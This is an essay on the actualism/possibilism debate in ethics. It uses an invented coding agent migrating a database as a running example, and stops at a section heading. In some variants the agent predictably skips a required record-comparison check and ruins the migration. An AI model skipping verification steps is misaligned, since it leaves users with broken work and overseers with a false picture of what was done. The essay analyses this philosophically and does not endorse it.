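# Should AI behaviour be judged against ideal choices or against what the system can actually achieve?

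## The question and a case that separates the answers

The actualism/possibilism debate in moral philosophy is about how much people's own foreseeable failings affect what they ought to do. Possibilists judge a choice by the best course of action it is part of, while actualists judge it by what the person would actually do next. The debate grew out of work on utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one with the best consequences, and took shape in the 1970s. It matters for AI because developers now give AI systems tasks that the systems could do well, will probably do badly, or cannot do at all, and someone has to decide what counts as good behaviour in each case.

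In the usual example, a graduate student who is about to give a paper as a job talk asks Professor Procrastinate to review it. If she agrees and writes the review, the student gets a first-rate job offer. If she declines, the student gets mediocre comments from someone else and a second-rate offer. If she agrees but never writes the review, the student gets no offer. She is able to write it, but if she agreed, she would later freely choose not to. Holly Goldman, who later published as Holly Smith, gave the original version in a 1978 essay, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019) treats the example as the standard case.

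Possibilists think the professor ought to agree, because an agent ought to do its part in the best course of action open to it, whether or not it would do the rest. Actualists think she ought to decline, because what an agent ought to do depends on what it would actually do after each choice. Cohen and Timmerman, in *Actualism, Possibilism, and the Nature of Consequentialism*, add two more families of views. Securitists hold that an agent ought to take the best course it can now ensure by forming the right intentions. Hybridists recognise two kinds of "ought" in order to keep part of both possibilism and actualism.

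According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, both sides can agree on how the outcomes rank and that the professor can write the review but won't. They disagree about whether "agree and then write it" should count as an option when she decides how to answer.

The academic setting doesn't matter either. In *Actualism and possibilism*, Timmerman and Cohen give the example of a woman whose friend invites her to a gig, where she could be supportive but would in fact be unkind about the music. They add that ethicists have not yet worked out which view is right.

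### A database migration

The same structure is easy to build with an AI system in the professor's place. The example below and its numbers are invented.

A company asks a coding agent, a language model that writes and runs software with little supervision, to move its customer records from an old database to a new one. If the agent accepts and finishes the job properly, the outcome is worth 10. If it accepts and botches the job, the outcome is worth 0. If it declines, a human engineer does the job more slowly, and the outcome is worth 6.

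Let p be the probability that the agent finishes properly once it has accepted. Accepting has an expected value of 10p + 0(1 − p) = 10p, and declining has a value of 6, so accepting is better only when p is greater than 0.6. The threshold depends on the stakes. If a botched migration destroyed records and was worth −20, accepting would be worth 30p − 20, and p would have to exceed about 0.87.

This arithmetic doesn't settle the matter, because p combines very different risks: the network might fail, the old database might contain an unnoticed error, or the agent might do something careless halfway through. Possibilists can include the first two in the sum. (Michael Zimmerman, a prominent possibilist, has defended a version of the view that works with expected values.) But they deny that an agent's own future misconduct, when the agent could avoid it, lowers the value of accepting in the way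 that a bad network does.

Three variants pull these things apart:

1. Missing access. The agent lacks permission to write to the new database and nobody will grant it in time. It can start the job and cannot finish it.
2. Late shortcut. The agent has every permission and could carry out each step on reaching it. Near the end, though, it would skip the check that compares the old records with the new ones, and no plan it makes now would change that.
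3. Checklist. As things stand, the agent would skip the same check. If it adopted a written checklist now, it would not.

An engineer who looked only at the success rate could not tell these cases apart, because in each one the agent, left as it is, accepts the job and botches it. The cases differ in why the agent fails and in whether anything it does when offered the job would prevent the failure.

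PhilPapers, an online index of philosophy, lists three features that a case must have for actualists and possibilists to disagree about it. First, the agent could do the act well, do it badly, or refrain. Second, doing it well is best, refraining is second best, and doing it badly is worst. Third, the agent would in fact do it badly. The missing-access variant lacks the first feature because the agent cannot finish. It raises the separate issue of whether ought implies can, the principle that an agent is obliged to do something only if it is able to do it.

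The late-shortcut variant has all three features and closely matches PhilPapers' example of Gifre, a man with a bag of cookies. Eating one would be best, eating none second best, and finishing the bag worst. Gifre could stop after one if he decided to at that point, but he won't decide to. Resolving now to put the bag away would not help, because he would change his mind after the first cookie. The checklist variant also has the three features, and differs from Gifre's situation only in that a resolution made now would work.

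According to PhilPapers, a person "could" do something later if an available schedule of intentions would lead to it. Whether a language model has intentions is a hard question, but for the migration case it is enough to read "intentions" as the plans and instructions that the agent writes down and then works from. The philosophers did not make this substitution themselves.

A second, more important difference between people and software lies in the likely causes of failure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes the professor's failure to an imperfect character, and concentrates on such failures because they drive most of the disagreement. It also notes that an agent might fail through ignorance, lack of dexterity, or an inability to grasp some later act. These other causes are probably the common ones in AI systems. Suppose the coding agent skips its check because the instruction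 to run it has dropped out of the text that the model is working from. It is hard to say whether this is more like Gifre and his cookies or the missing permission, because neither "would not" nor "could not" describes it well.

### Three yardsticks

To ask whether an AI system should meet an ideal is to ask at least two different things, because "ideal" may mean the best that anything could do or the best that this system could do. It helps to keep three yardsticks apart:

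- the unrestricted ideal: what a flawless agent would do, even if this system has no way of doing it;
- the best this system could do: the best course of action made up of steps that it is able to take;
- the best given what it will do: the best choice now, holding fixed how the system would behave afterwards.

Possibilism judges a system against the best that system could do. Every definition of possibilism in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy restricts the agent's duties to acts the agent can perform, so a possibilist does not blame the professor for failing to write a review in a language she has never learned. People easily mistake possibilism for the unrestricted ideal, partly because of its name and partly because actualists complain that possibilists are too idealistic.

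The variants show where the yardsticks differ. When the access right is missing, a flawless agent (one with the right permissions, among other things) would get the company an outcome worth 10, while the best this agent could get is 6. In the late-shortcut variant, the best this agent could do is worth 10, because every step is within its power, but the best given what it will do is worth 6. The third yardstick is ambiguous in the checklist variant, because "what it will do" depends on whether we forecast from the agent's present habits, which lead to a botched job, or suppose that it adopts the checklist, which leads to a finished one. Securitism is largely an attempt to specify which forecast should count.

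The contrast between ideal choices and what a system "can actually achieve" is ambiguous. Someone who says an agent can achieve only 6 may mean that a better result is beyond its abilities, or merely that it won't produce one.

### Standards, targets and two kinds of duty

A standard for judging behaviour is different from an instruction that produces good behaviour. Fred Feldman, a possibilist, illustrated this with an ornery child who always does the opposite of what adults tell him. Hundreds of lives depend on the child turning right, so he ought to turn right, but the adults ought to tell him to turn left. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes the example as part of Feldman's answer to an objection about moral advice. The point also applies to the design of AI systems, though this is an inference, since Feldman was writing about people.

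The standard is what behaviour is judged against, and the target is what designers write down, reward or train for. The company's standard might be that every record arrives intact. Yet it might reward the coding agent for turning down any migration above a certain size, because it has found that this leads to fewer ruined databases. Or it might tell the agent to run each check twice, expecting it to run each one once. Neither target describes what the company thinks a good migration is. An experiment showing that one target trains better systems than another therefore does not by itself show which standard is correct. Nor does a sound argument for a standard settle what designers should train for.

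Philosophers also distinguish objective duties, which depend on all the relevant facts, from subjective duties, which depend on what the agent believes or has evidence for. In *Dated Rightness and Moral Imperfection*, Goldman (1976) describes a doctor who gives penicillin to a pneumonia patient with an undetected allergy to it. The doctor's choice is subjectively right but objectively wrong. A coding agent with an excellent record on similar jobs would be in the same position if it accepted a migration that a hidden fault in the old database then ruined.

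The debate is mostly about objective duties, which affects how to read the migration case. Goldman assumes that there is always a definite fact about what an agent would do if it acted differently. On that assumption, the agent either would or would not finish the migration, and a figure like 0.6 only measures somebody's uncertainty about which. The threshold therefore belongs to subjective duty. Goldman doubts that people can often judge objective rightness, since they rarely know all the consequences of an act, but she thinks the idea comes first, as the model for constructing judgments about what an uncertain agent should do. She also expects that probabilistic versions of her principles would be fairly easy to build. For an AI system, the subjective question will usually be the practical one, with the added difficulty that the agent may have poor evidence about its own reliability.

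Goldman asks which act is best in the circumstances, and sets aside at the outset whether the person who performs it deserves praise or blame. We can likewise ask whether the coding agent ought to accept the job without deciding whether software can be blameworthy, or whether the developer is to blame for a ruined database.

### How the debate began

The starting point was a two-page paper, Hector-Neri Castañeda's *A Problem for Utilitarianism* (1968), which argued that utilitarianism contradicts itself. The argument needs two premises. The first is a principle from deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, which says that a duty to do two things together brings with it a duty to do each:

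O(A & B) → O(A) & O(B)

The second is a statement of utilitarianism: a person ought to do something if and only if it would produce a greater balance of good over bad than any alternative open to them.

Fred Westphal gives the example of a teacher, Tom, whose pupils learn best if, on warm days, he opens the window and shuts the door. Doing both is better than anything else Tom could do, so by the utilitarian premise he ought to do both. By the conjunction principle, he then ought to open the window and he ought to shut the door. But under the utilitarian premise, an act is a duty only if it does more good than every alternative. Each of the two acts must therefore do more good than the other, which is impossible.

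Lars Bergström replied that Tom can both open the window and shut the door, so neither act is an alternative to the other in the relevant sense. Dag Prawitz and Westphal instead tried assigning times to acts, so that each act has to be better only than the other things the person could do at that time. They also proposed that an act is permissible when it belongs to the best available set of acts. Cohen and Timmerman regard this proposal as, in effect, the earliest defence of possibilism.

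Harold Zellner then found a case that the time labels do not fix. In Cohen and Timmerman's version, Bill can agree to teach a colleague's class next week and then teach it, which would be best. He can instead suggest George, an inferior instructor, which would be second best. But if Bill agreed, he would not turn up, which would be the worst outcome. The utilitarian premise implies that Bill ought to agree and teach, and the conjunction principle then implies that he ought to agree. Yet agreeing, considered alone, would lead to an empty classroom and so do less good than suggesting George, so the utilitarian premise also implies that it is not the case that he ought to agree. The contradiction returns, and it now depends on what Bill himself would later do. The migration case has the same structure, with a coding agent in Bill's place and a human engineer in George's.

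Two 1976 papers, Goldman's and Jordan Howard Sobel's *Utilitarianism and past and future mistakes*, turned the puzzle about logic into a dispute about ethics. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Goldman and Sobel independently produced the first versions of actualism.

Goldman began from the observation that duties have dates. A lecturer has promised her students a list of paper topics on Wednesday, and arrives without one. If ought implies can, then on Wednesday it is false that she ought to hand over the list, because she can't. That seems to let her off far too easily. Goldman's answer is that as of Tuesday night, when she could still have prepared it, she ought to have given the students the list on Wednesday, and she violated that earlier duty. A full statement of a duty thus needs two times, the time at which the agent has the duty and the time of the act. (In the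 migration case the first of these is the moment of the offer.)

The most natural rule for what an agent ought to do at a future time compares each act with whatever else the agent could do at that time, but this can produce conflicting duties. Goldman tests the rule on Jones, a faculty member who can go to the office and there either attend a meeting or see a student. At the meeting, voting for a worthwhile motion is better than voting against it. With the student, encouraging him to get psychiatric help is better than discouraging him. Under the rule, it is therefore true in the morning that Jones ought to vote for the motion at a certain hour and also ought to encourage the student at that same hour, though she cannot do both. Any workable rule has to compare futures that branch off from the present, which raises the question of whether to count a future that the agent could bring about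 but would not. Goldman concluded that people should take their moral limitations into account and sometimes choose what a character in Iris Murdoch's novel *The Bell* calls the "lower act".

### The debate and AI research

The names "actualism" and "possibilism" make further work harder to search for, because metaphysicians use them for different views. In metaphysics, actualism is the view that everything there is actually exists, and possibilism is the view that there are also merely possible things. Neither view implies an answer to the case of the professor who puts off reviews.

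Searches of preprints and the open web found no AI work that applies the ethical debate by name. This fits a complaint in *Metanormative Theory for RL Based Moral Agents* about a recent trend of designing artificial moral agents with reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, while setting moral philosophy aside. Most links between the debate and AI are therefore inferences from one literature to the other.

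The closest related work, *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Shea-Blymyer and Abbas, 2024), uses formal logic meant to let designers check whether a trained agent has the right obligations, and change its policy (its rule for choosing an action in each situation) when the policy violates them. The running example is a drone carrying biohazardous material to a hospital. The reward is 10 points at the hospital and −1 everywhere else, so the trained drone takes the shortest route. The designers also want it to keep away from a children's playground, and they write this as a separate obligation instead of adjusting the reward. The obligation is to avoid the playground with high probability, because the drone sometimes slips off course and avoiding it with certainty might be impossible.

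Shea-Blymyer and Abbas distinguish what an agent ought to ensure by its best immediate action from what it ought to ensure by following its best policy for all time. The second idea adapts work by the philosopher John Horty. In the late-shortcut variant, the agent has no immediate obligation to ensure that the job gets finished, because it could accept the migration and still skip the check. It does have a strategic obligation to ensure this, because its best policy is to accept and then run the check, which guarantees a finished job.

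Both kinds of obligation rest on the same way of valuing an action, which is standard in reinforcement learning:

Q(K) = Σ Pr(m′ | m) · max Q(K′)

Here K is the action, m is the present moment, m′ ranges over the moments that might follow, and K′ ranges over the actions available then. The "max" means that each action is valued assuming the agent will choose the best available action at every later point. In the late-shortcut variant, an agent that accepts can later run the check, which is worth 10, or skip it, which is worth 0. The maximum is 10, so accepting beats declining by 10 to 6. If we replace "max" with the choice the agent would really make, which is to skip the check, accepting scores 0.

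The formula thus assigns a first step much the same value as a possibilist would, although Shea-Blymyer and Abbas designed their logic for checking policies and the comparison with possibilism is an inference. The two calculations give the same answer for an agent that follows its best policy. They differ only when there is a predictable shortfall, meaning a failure that someone can foresee at the moment of choice.

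## Judging an agent by the best course open to it

Stated exactly, possibilism takes in everything an agent can still do. In the standard definition, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives, an agent ought at time t to do A at time t′ if and only if:

- it can do A at t′, and
- A is part of the best set of acts it can perform between t′ and the last moment at which it can act at all.

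Cohen and Timmerman add that only one of these duties is basic, the duty to carry out the best lifelong course, and that every smaller duty depends on it. The professor who puts off reviews ought to agree to the review only because the best course includes both agreeing to it and writing it.

This standard depends on what it means to say that an agent "can" do something. Goldman, who set out the view carefully before rejecting it, explained ability over time as a chain. She is able now to buy a Coke in five minutes because she can get up from her desk, will then be able to walk to the machine, and will then be able to put in a quarter. This is true whether or not she would in fact get up. If she types for another minute, somebody else will buy the last Coke and she will have lost the ability.

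### Accessible worlds and expected value

Fred Feldman stated possibilism in terms of possible worlds, which are complete ways that things could go. A world is accessible to an agent at a time if the agent can still bring it about at that time. The agent ought then to see to it that p if and only if p occurs in some accessible world and no accessible world without p is at least as good as that one.

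The late-shortcut variant of the migration case needs only three worlds: the careful world, where the agent accepts and runs the check (worth 10), the declined world (worth 6), and the botched world, where it accepts and skips the check (worth 0). The agent accepts in the careful world, and the only world where it doesn't accept is the declined world, which is worse. So the agent ought to accept, and by the same reasoning it ought to run the check. If the agent accepted, it would actually skip the check, but the formula does not take this into account. If the agent lacks write access, the careful world is not accessible, so the declined world is the best one left and the agent ought to decline.

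The result is stranger in the checklist variant, where the agent could run the check with or without a written checklist but would skip it without one. Running the check unaided would be just as good as writing the checklist first and then running it, so the agent has no duty to write the checklist. If writing it takes even a little time, the agent ought not to write it, even though the customer's records will be lost unless it does.

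Feldman's formula takes the value of each world as given, but real agents rarely know it. Michael Zimmerman therefore ties duty to evidence. In a case he takes from Frank Jackson, a physician, Jill, can treat a patient's skin complaint with one of three drugs. Drug A would in fact be best, Jill believes that B would be, and the evidence available to her favours C. Zimmerman thinks she ought to give C. A review of his 2008 book *Living with Uncertainty* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews sets out the resulting formula. An agent ought to perform an act if it can either perform it or refrain, and if, for every complete course of action that omits the act, it has one that includes the act and is better on its evidence. "Better" means roughly "higher in expected value", though Zimmerman makes adjustments, for example to stop a momentous but extremely unlikely outcome from outweighing everything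 else.

Suppose the coding agent's evidence implies a 20% chance that an outside fault would ruin even a careful migration. Accepting the job and running the check then has an expected value of 8, compared with 6 for declining, so the agent ought to accept. If the chance of a fault is 50%, the expected value of accepting falls to 5 and the agent ought to decline. Neither calculation includes the chance that the agent will skip the check, even if that chance is 95% based on logs from earlier jobs.

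The final version of Zimmerman's formula concerns attempts instead of acts. This distinction probably matters more for software than for professors. The risk that the agent tries to run the check and gets it wrong counts, because it lowers the value of trying, but the risk that the agent never tries does not count. According to *Ignorance and Moral Obligation* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Zimmerman revised his view significantly in a later book, in response to a challenge from Holly Smith (formerly Holly Goldman).

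### The case for leaving predictions out

One reason to ignore even a 95% chance of failure, as possibilism does, is that this keeps an agent's duties consistent. If every one of the best worlds contains both A and B, then every one of them contains A, so a duty to do both brings with it a duty to do each. The conjunction principle, which caused so much trouble for utilitarians, therefore holds. An agent also can't have two duties that are impossible to fulfil together, since no world contains both acts. Goldman's faculty member, Jones, no longer has to vote at the meeting and counsel the student at the same hour, but ought to do whichever belongs to the best course.

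Possibilism also keeps duties stable over time. Cohen and Timmerman describe Alice, who has promised to attend her ex-partner's wedding and could go and stay sober, but would get drunk if she went. Possibilists think she ought to go and not drink, and that if she goes, she still ought not to drink. Cohen and Timmerman argue that rival views can give an agent a duty today that will inevitably reverse before it is time to act on it, even if the agent does nothing wrong in between.

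Possibilists also don't have to assume that there are settled facts about what a person would freely do, an assumption that *Probabilism* (2023) challenges. Feldman's formula mentions only what the agent could do, so it would work unchanged if there were no such facts.

The moral argument is probably the one most people find persuasive. If Alice's tendency to drink cancelled her duty to attend, she would get out of a promise by having a bad character. Zimmerman complains that actualists excuse people too easily in this way. Possibilists hold that a disposition to do wrong does not cancel a duty, so the coding agent that would cut a corner has the same duties as one that would not, provided both can do the work.

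### "Won't" and "can't"

The political philosopher David Estlund defends part of this thought. Critics often reject demanding theories of justice by arguing that people will never live up to them. In *Human Nature and the Limits (If Any) of Political Philosophy* (2011), Estlund grants for the sake of argument that a requirement fails if people can't meet it, but denies that it fails if they merely won't. In *Precis of Utopophobia* (2020), he gives the example that he won't dance like a chicken during a lecture, although he easily could. On his account, a person can do something if they would tend to succeed, provided they tried and didn't give up.

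His harder case is Bill, who dumps his rubbish by the roadside and is too selfish to bring himself to stop. Nothing else prevents him. Estlund thinks it would be silly for Bill to offer this as a reason why he is not required to stop. If Nina and Kim queue up behind him with the same excuse, and the rest of humanity behind them, the answer to each is the same. (Estlund sets aside phobias, addictions and compulsions, which may be real excuses.)

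Southwood (2015), in *The Relevance of Human Nature*, accepts the verdict on Bill but not its extension to human nature. He thinks a trait belongs to human nature only if the person could have done little or nothing in the past to change it. If no class or effort of will would ever have made Bill able to bring himself to stop, it is far from obvious that he acts wrongly. Southwood expects such cases to be very rare, since selfish people can change, as Scrooge did. But they may be common among trained models. A model does not choose its training, and unless it can work around its habits, as the agent with the checklist can, it may never have had a chance to correct them. Estlund's argument therefore gives possibilists less support when applied to a trained model than when applied to a procrastinating professor.

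Estlund takes no side between possibilists and actualists, but he rejects the conjunction principle, which holds that if you ought to do two things together, you ought to do each of them. He compares this to steak sauce, which is good with steak but not necessarily good by itself. His political example is Joseph Carens's imagined economy, in which everybody earns as much as they can and the state then redistributes the income equally. If people would slack off, perhaps society ought not to set this system up, even though it may still be true that society ought to set it up and comply with it.

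One can take the same position on the migration. "Accept the job and run every check" can remain the standard even when everyone knows that the agent will skip a check, and this leaves open whether the agent ought to accept. That is enough for anyone who only wants to keep low expectations from lowering the standard. Possibilists also infer that the agent ought to accept the job, and the main objections all concern that inference.

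### When the first step leads to disaster

Goldman imagines considering whether to volunteer to run her department's placement service, which finds jobs for graduate students. If she worked hard, she would do it superbly. But she is lazy and would shirk, leaving most of the students without jobs. If she doesn't volunteer, a competent and hardworking colleague will take the post. Possibilists have to hold that she ought to volunteer.

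This is harder to accept when the stakes are higher. Cohen and Timmerman suppose that if Alice drank at the wedding, she would drive home and kill three pedestrians, whatever she had decided beforehand. Possibilists still think she ought to accept the invitation. By the same reasoning, the coding agent ought to accept the migration even if a botched job would destroy every record the company has, because a careful migration is still the best outcome it can bring about.

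Zimmerman and Patricia Greenspan, who defended possibilism against Goldman in 1978, reply by separating unconditional duties from conditional ones. Alice has an unconditional duty to go and stay sober. Given that she would get drunk, she also has a conditional duty to decline. To find the agent's conditional duty, we set aside the worlds in which the check gets run and pick the best of the rest, which for the late-shortcut variant is the declined world. The same reasoning supports using a checklist, since an agent that would skip the check without one ought, given that fact, to write one.

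Estlund gives a reason for putting the unconditional duty first. The professor has a duty to decline only because he is going to break his duty to accept and write, but his duty to accept and write doesn't depend on his breaking the duty to decline.

Cohen and Timmerman think that all this only makes possibilism's problem easier to accept. People who judge acts by their results want to say that agents ought to bring about the best outcome they can over time, and also that agents ought always to act in the way that would turn out best. Possibilists can say only the first. Woodard, in *What's wrong with possibilism*, grants that possibilists can explain what is wrong when Smith agrees to help a charity and then fails to turn up, because Smith ought to have agreed and helped, and he didn't help. By the same reasoning, the coding agent was wrong to skip the check, not to accept the offer. That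 seems right as an explanation after the fact, but whoever has to answer the offer still needs to know whether to accept, and an agent that acts on its unconditional duty to accept will ruin the database.

### Plane tickets and other people

Woodard presses the objection with a case in which only Smith's own interests are at stake. Smith could buy a plane ticket and board the plane, which would be best for him, but if he bought the ticket he would not board. It is hard to believe that this is irrelevant to whether he should buy it. If a prudent person takes account of such facts, it would be odd for a moral person to ignore them. Goldman makes the same point about a woman whose doctor recommends a diaphragm over the Pill. She chooses the Pill because she knows she would sometimes not bother with the diaphragm, and Goldman finds her choice perfectly rational.

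Zimmerman replies that he treats the two kinds of case alike, because what matters in both is what a person controls. Smith controls whether he boards, so he ought to buy the ticket and board. This answers the charge of inconsistency, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that it may leave possibilists with the wrong verdict about the ticket. It adds that intuitions about such cases are at best mixed in the literature on rational choice. The example therefore weakens possibilism but does not refute it.

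Possibilists who appeal to control must also explain why they treat an agent's own failings differently from everyone else's. People avoid leaving confidential files around the office because others might read them, and possibilists accept this. Goldman asks why someone who can't resist reading such files should not plan around that weakness too. A person can decide today not to read them tomorrow, but can also change their mind, so control over one's later acts is no more direct than control over other people's. Woodard notes that even rule consequentialists, who judge acts by the rules it would be best for people to follow, usually allow exceptions when the stakes are high enough, whereas possibilists allow none. He prefers a moderate view on which both what an act would lead to and its being part of a good pattern can count in its favour.

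The distinction between oneself and others is especially hard to draw for AI systems. Suppose that one copy of a model is deciding whether to accept the migration, and that a second copy, started an hour later, is supposed to run the check but would skip it. If the two copies are one agent, possibilists ignore the second copy's negligence and conclude that the job should go ahead. If they are two agents, the negligence is someone else's and the first copy ought to decline, even though the database and the likely outcome are the same. Possibilists therefore need to define what counts as a single agent before they can say what such a system ought to do.

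### Good advice that is false

Goldman's remaining objection concerns advice. You might tell a politically radical friend to turn down a job at a university whose social climate would make him a conservative elitist. She thinks that if this is good advice, you should reason the same way about your own susceptibility to pressure. Similarly, if a sensible adviser would tell the professor to decline the review, it seems the professor ought to decline.

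Feldman, who gives the example of an ornery child who turns right only when told "left", denies that the second claim follows from the first. He argues that advisers have their own duty, which is to do the best they can, and that sometimes "to advise in the best possible way, we must give false advice." On his view, the adviser should tell the professor to decline, because nothing the adviser says will get the review written, but the professor still ought to agree and write it.

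A company instructing an agent can be in the same position as the adviser. In the late-shortcut variant, telling the agent to accept and run every check leads to an outcome worth 0, and telling it to decline leads to one worth 6. If the company can give only these two instructions, it ought to tell the agent to decline. A possibilist would say that the company is right to give this instruction, even though it is false that the agent ought to decline. If the company later graded the agent against its instructions, it would give the agent full marks for declining, and nobody would notice that the agent could have done the job properly.

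Unlike the professor's adviser, the company can do more than give instructions. It could retrain the agent, or move the comparison of old and new records into a separate program that runs automatically. Feldman's rule covers these options too, so telling the agent to decline is right only if the company has no better option. In the checklist variant, a different instruction is enough to do better, because telling the agent to write a checklist leads to an outcome worth 10.

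When the company makes this choice, possibilists and actualists should agree about how to treat the agent's bad habits, because those habits are not the company's own. They would disagree about how to treat the company's habits. Suppose the agent is safe to use only if an employee reads its logs every evening, and the company could keep this up but would stop after a week. A possibilist would still conclude that the company ought to deploy the agent and keep reading the logs.

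## Judging an agent by what it would in fact do

An actualist would give that company different advice. If the employee would stop reading the logs after a week, and an unwatched agent would do more harm than good, the company ought not to deploy it. In the basic definition, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives, an agent ought at time t to do A at time t′ if and only if:

- it can do A at t′, and
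- what would happen if it did A is better than what would happen if it did any alternative at t′.

"What would happen" includes the agent's own later free choices. This is why the professor ought to decline the review and the coding agent in the late-shortcut variant ought to decline the migration.

Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter defended the view in *Oughts, Options, and Actualism* (1986). Possibilists stress that agreeing is part of the best thing the professor could do. Jackson and Pargetter reply that it is also part of the worst, which is what would happen. Baker, in *Knowing Yourself*, quotes their example of someone who knows she ought to book a taxi if she is going to drink too much tonight. They argue that if possibilism were true, it would be wrong for her even to ask herself whether she will drink too much, which they think is absurd.

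The way we treat other people's failings also supports actualism. Louise (2007), in *Moral Demands and Not Doing the Best One Can*, imagines two people drowning in a lake and two bystanders who could each rescue one. One bystander does nothing. It would be absurd for the other to save one person and then stop because ideally each bystander would have saved one. She has to treat the first bystander's failure as a fact when deciding what to do. Actualists think people should treat their own predictable failures the same way.

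Louise finds this last step less obvious, because a person's later acts are still up to them. She discusses a case from Lloyd Humberstone in which a concentration camp doctor will perform a sadistic experiment on a prisoner. Since he will do it, giving the prisoner an anaesthetic would make things better. But it seems wrong for the doctor to treat the torture as settled when he could choose not to commit it.

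### Two duties for one morning

The basic definition also has a technical problem, which Goldman found by adding detail to her example of Jones, the faculty member. The best thing Jones could do is go to the office, attend the meeting and vote for the motion. The second best is to stay at home, do research for her lectures and write the notes. The worst is to go to the office and discourage the student from getting help, which is what she would do if she went in.

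Under the definition, Jones ought to do the whole sequence "go in, attend, vote", because doing all of it would have the best result available. But the definition also implies that she ought to stay at home, because the single act of going in would lead to the worst result and staying at home would lead to a better one. She can't do both. The conflict arises because the definition covers acts of any length, and the longer act includes the later steps that lead to the good result.

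Goldman avoided the conflict in 1976 by starting with the acts available immediately and working forward:

1. Compare the acts that the agent can do now by what would actually follow each of them. The agent ought to do the one with the best sequel.
2. Look at the acts that could come directly after that one, and compare them in the same way.
3. Repeat for each later step.

Jones can now either go in or stay at home, and what would follow is better if she stays at home. Once she is there, doing research is better than doing laundry, and writing the notes is then better than fixing lunch. We never assess the vote, because it would come only after going in, which she ought not to do.

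Sobel's version, also from 1976, compares whole lives. A life is a complete sequence of acts up to the last one the agent can perform. An agent can secure a life if she can immediately do something that the rest of that life would follow. Jones can't secure any life that includes the vote, because nothing she could do at the first moment would lead to it. She ought to do whatever belongs to the best life she can secure, which begins with staying at home.

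Both repairs give Jones a single consistent plan. (Goldman revised her repair in 1978, after finding that simultaneous acts caused further trouble.) But under either repair, Jones has no duty to vote, not even one that something else outweighs. Likewise, the coding agent has no duty to accept the migration and run the check.

### Duties relative to a set of options

Jackson and Pargetter keep both of Jones's duties and deny that the two conflict in any troubling way. *The Stakes of the Actualism-Possibilism Dispute* (2009) quotes a passage in which they separate the evaluation of options, which should depend on what the agent would do, from the selection of options to compare. If the options are going in and staying at home, Jones ought to stay at home. If the options are all the courses of action open to her that morning, she ought to go in, attend and vote. Likewise, the professor ought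 to agree and write the review, but she ought not to agree. Jackson and Pargetter therefore reject the conjunction principle.

The professor can still do everything she ought to do, by saying yes and writing the review. *Chancy Decisions and Actualist Obligations* (2009) quotes Jackson and Pargetter as saying that she ought to say no because she would not write the review if she said yes. If she did say yes and write it, that reason would be false, and she would never have had a duty to say no. The coding agent can likewise do everything it ought to do by accepting the migration and running the check.

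The view is less helpful to someone deciding how to answer an invitation. Jackson later replied that only the narrower duty can guide action, because the professor can't now ensure that she will write the review. Timmerman and Swenson (2019) object in *How to Be an Actualist and Blame People* that following that duty would require the professor to break her other one.

Baker objects that Jackson and Pargetter's view gets wrong what people mean when they give advice. Bob has just lost a tennis match and is furious. He ought to shake his opponent's hand, but if he approached his opponent, he would freely choose to attack him. One guru tells Bob to walk away, and a second tells him to shake hands peacefully. On Jackson and Pargetter's view, both are right and they aren't disagreeing, because they have different sets of options in mind. But they plainly seem to disagree. If the second guru had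 told Bob to watch less television, the first could fairly have replied that this wasn't what they were talking about, but he can't say that about shaking hands.

Two verdicts would be less of a problem for someone grading the coding agent afterwards than for the agent itself, which can give only one answer to the offer. An evaluator could record both that the agent was right to decline, given its habits, and that it fell short of a careful migration.

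Jackson and Pargetter's approach also produces odd results when it groups several alternatives together as "not doing A". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes someone who could go to work, gamble at home or kill someone at home, ranked from best to worst. If he did not gamble, he would kill. Gambling is better than that, so the approach implies that he ought to gamble, even though going to work is better still. Jackson and Pargetter can answer that he ought to go to work when the choice is among all three. Cohen and Timmerman avoid the problem by defining actualism differently, so that an act has to beat each specific alternative, not just what the agent would do instead.

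The same mistake is easy to make when testing software. Suppose the coding agent could copy only the archived records, an outcome worth 2, and would botch the whole migration if it didn't. A test that compared only copying the archive with not copying it would favour copying, although handing the job to the engineer is worth 6.

### Getting off the hook

The most common moral objection to actualism is that it excuses people for having a bad character. Timmerman and Swenson give the case of Gabi, who has $500. If she keeps it until tomorrow, she will be able to save three lives, but she would buy a tablet instead, and nothing she intends today would change that. Knowing this, and wanting to avoid doing wrong, she buys the tablet today. Actualists have to say that buying it tomorrow would be wrong but buying it today is permissible. Yet the date seems irrelevant, since three people die either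 way.

The objection is more serious when the act itself is terrible. Suppose a murderer could kill nobody today and nobody tomorrow. If he killed one person today, he would kill nobody tomorrow, but if he killed nobody today, he would kill ten people tomorrow. Goldman's, Sobel's, and Jackson and Pargetter's versions all imply that he ought to kill someone today, although Jackson and Pargetter can add that by killing he breaks a duty to kill nobody on either day.

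Actualists can reply that the other verdict leads to ten deaths. This is a good reply from a bystander who can influence only what the murderer does today, but a much weaker one from the murderer, who can save all eleven people by stopping.

Timmerman and Swenson offer actualists two ways to say that Gabi is to blame. One is to adopt Jackson and Pargetter's view, on which she breaks a duty to keep the money and save the three lives. The other is to trace her blame to her earlier choices. If Gabi would buy the tablet tomorrow because years of selfish choices have made her selfish, she can be to blame for today's purchase even though the purchase is permissible. If she had no part in becoming selfish, actualists who take this route must say she is blameless. Timmerman and Swenson admit that this is still somewhat counterintuitive, but they think the intuition that she is to blame comes mostly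 from assuming that her character is her own fault.

Actualists also turn the objection against possibilists. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version of their case, Apathetic Andy could spend tonight playing video games or reading the philosopher Peter Singer, and could give his spare money to charity tomorrow either way. The two courses are equally good, and no other is better, but Andy will give the money away only if he reads Singer. Possibilists have to permit him to play video games, since that is part of a best course of action, whereas actualists say he ought to read Singer. The coding agent in the checklist variant is in the same position, and actualists say it ought to write the checklist.

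Timmerman and Swenson's version, Lazy Larry, is a harder case for possibilists. Larry hates philosophy, and his opponents would get a little extra joy from playing against him. Given his beliefs, the best he can do is play tonight and donate tomorrow, so possibilists must say that he has a subjective duty not to read Singer, even though he is confident that he won't donate unless he does. They can't reply that he will be to blame tomorrow for not donating, because he may be wrong about himself and donate after all. They could say that he is to blame for playing even though playing is permissible, but then he might be to blame whether he plays or reads. Both views excuse some people too easily, so the excuse objection gives little reason to prefer one to the other.

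### May an agent treat its own choices as data?

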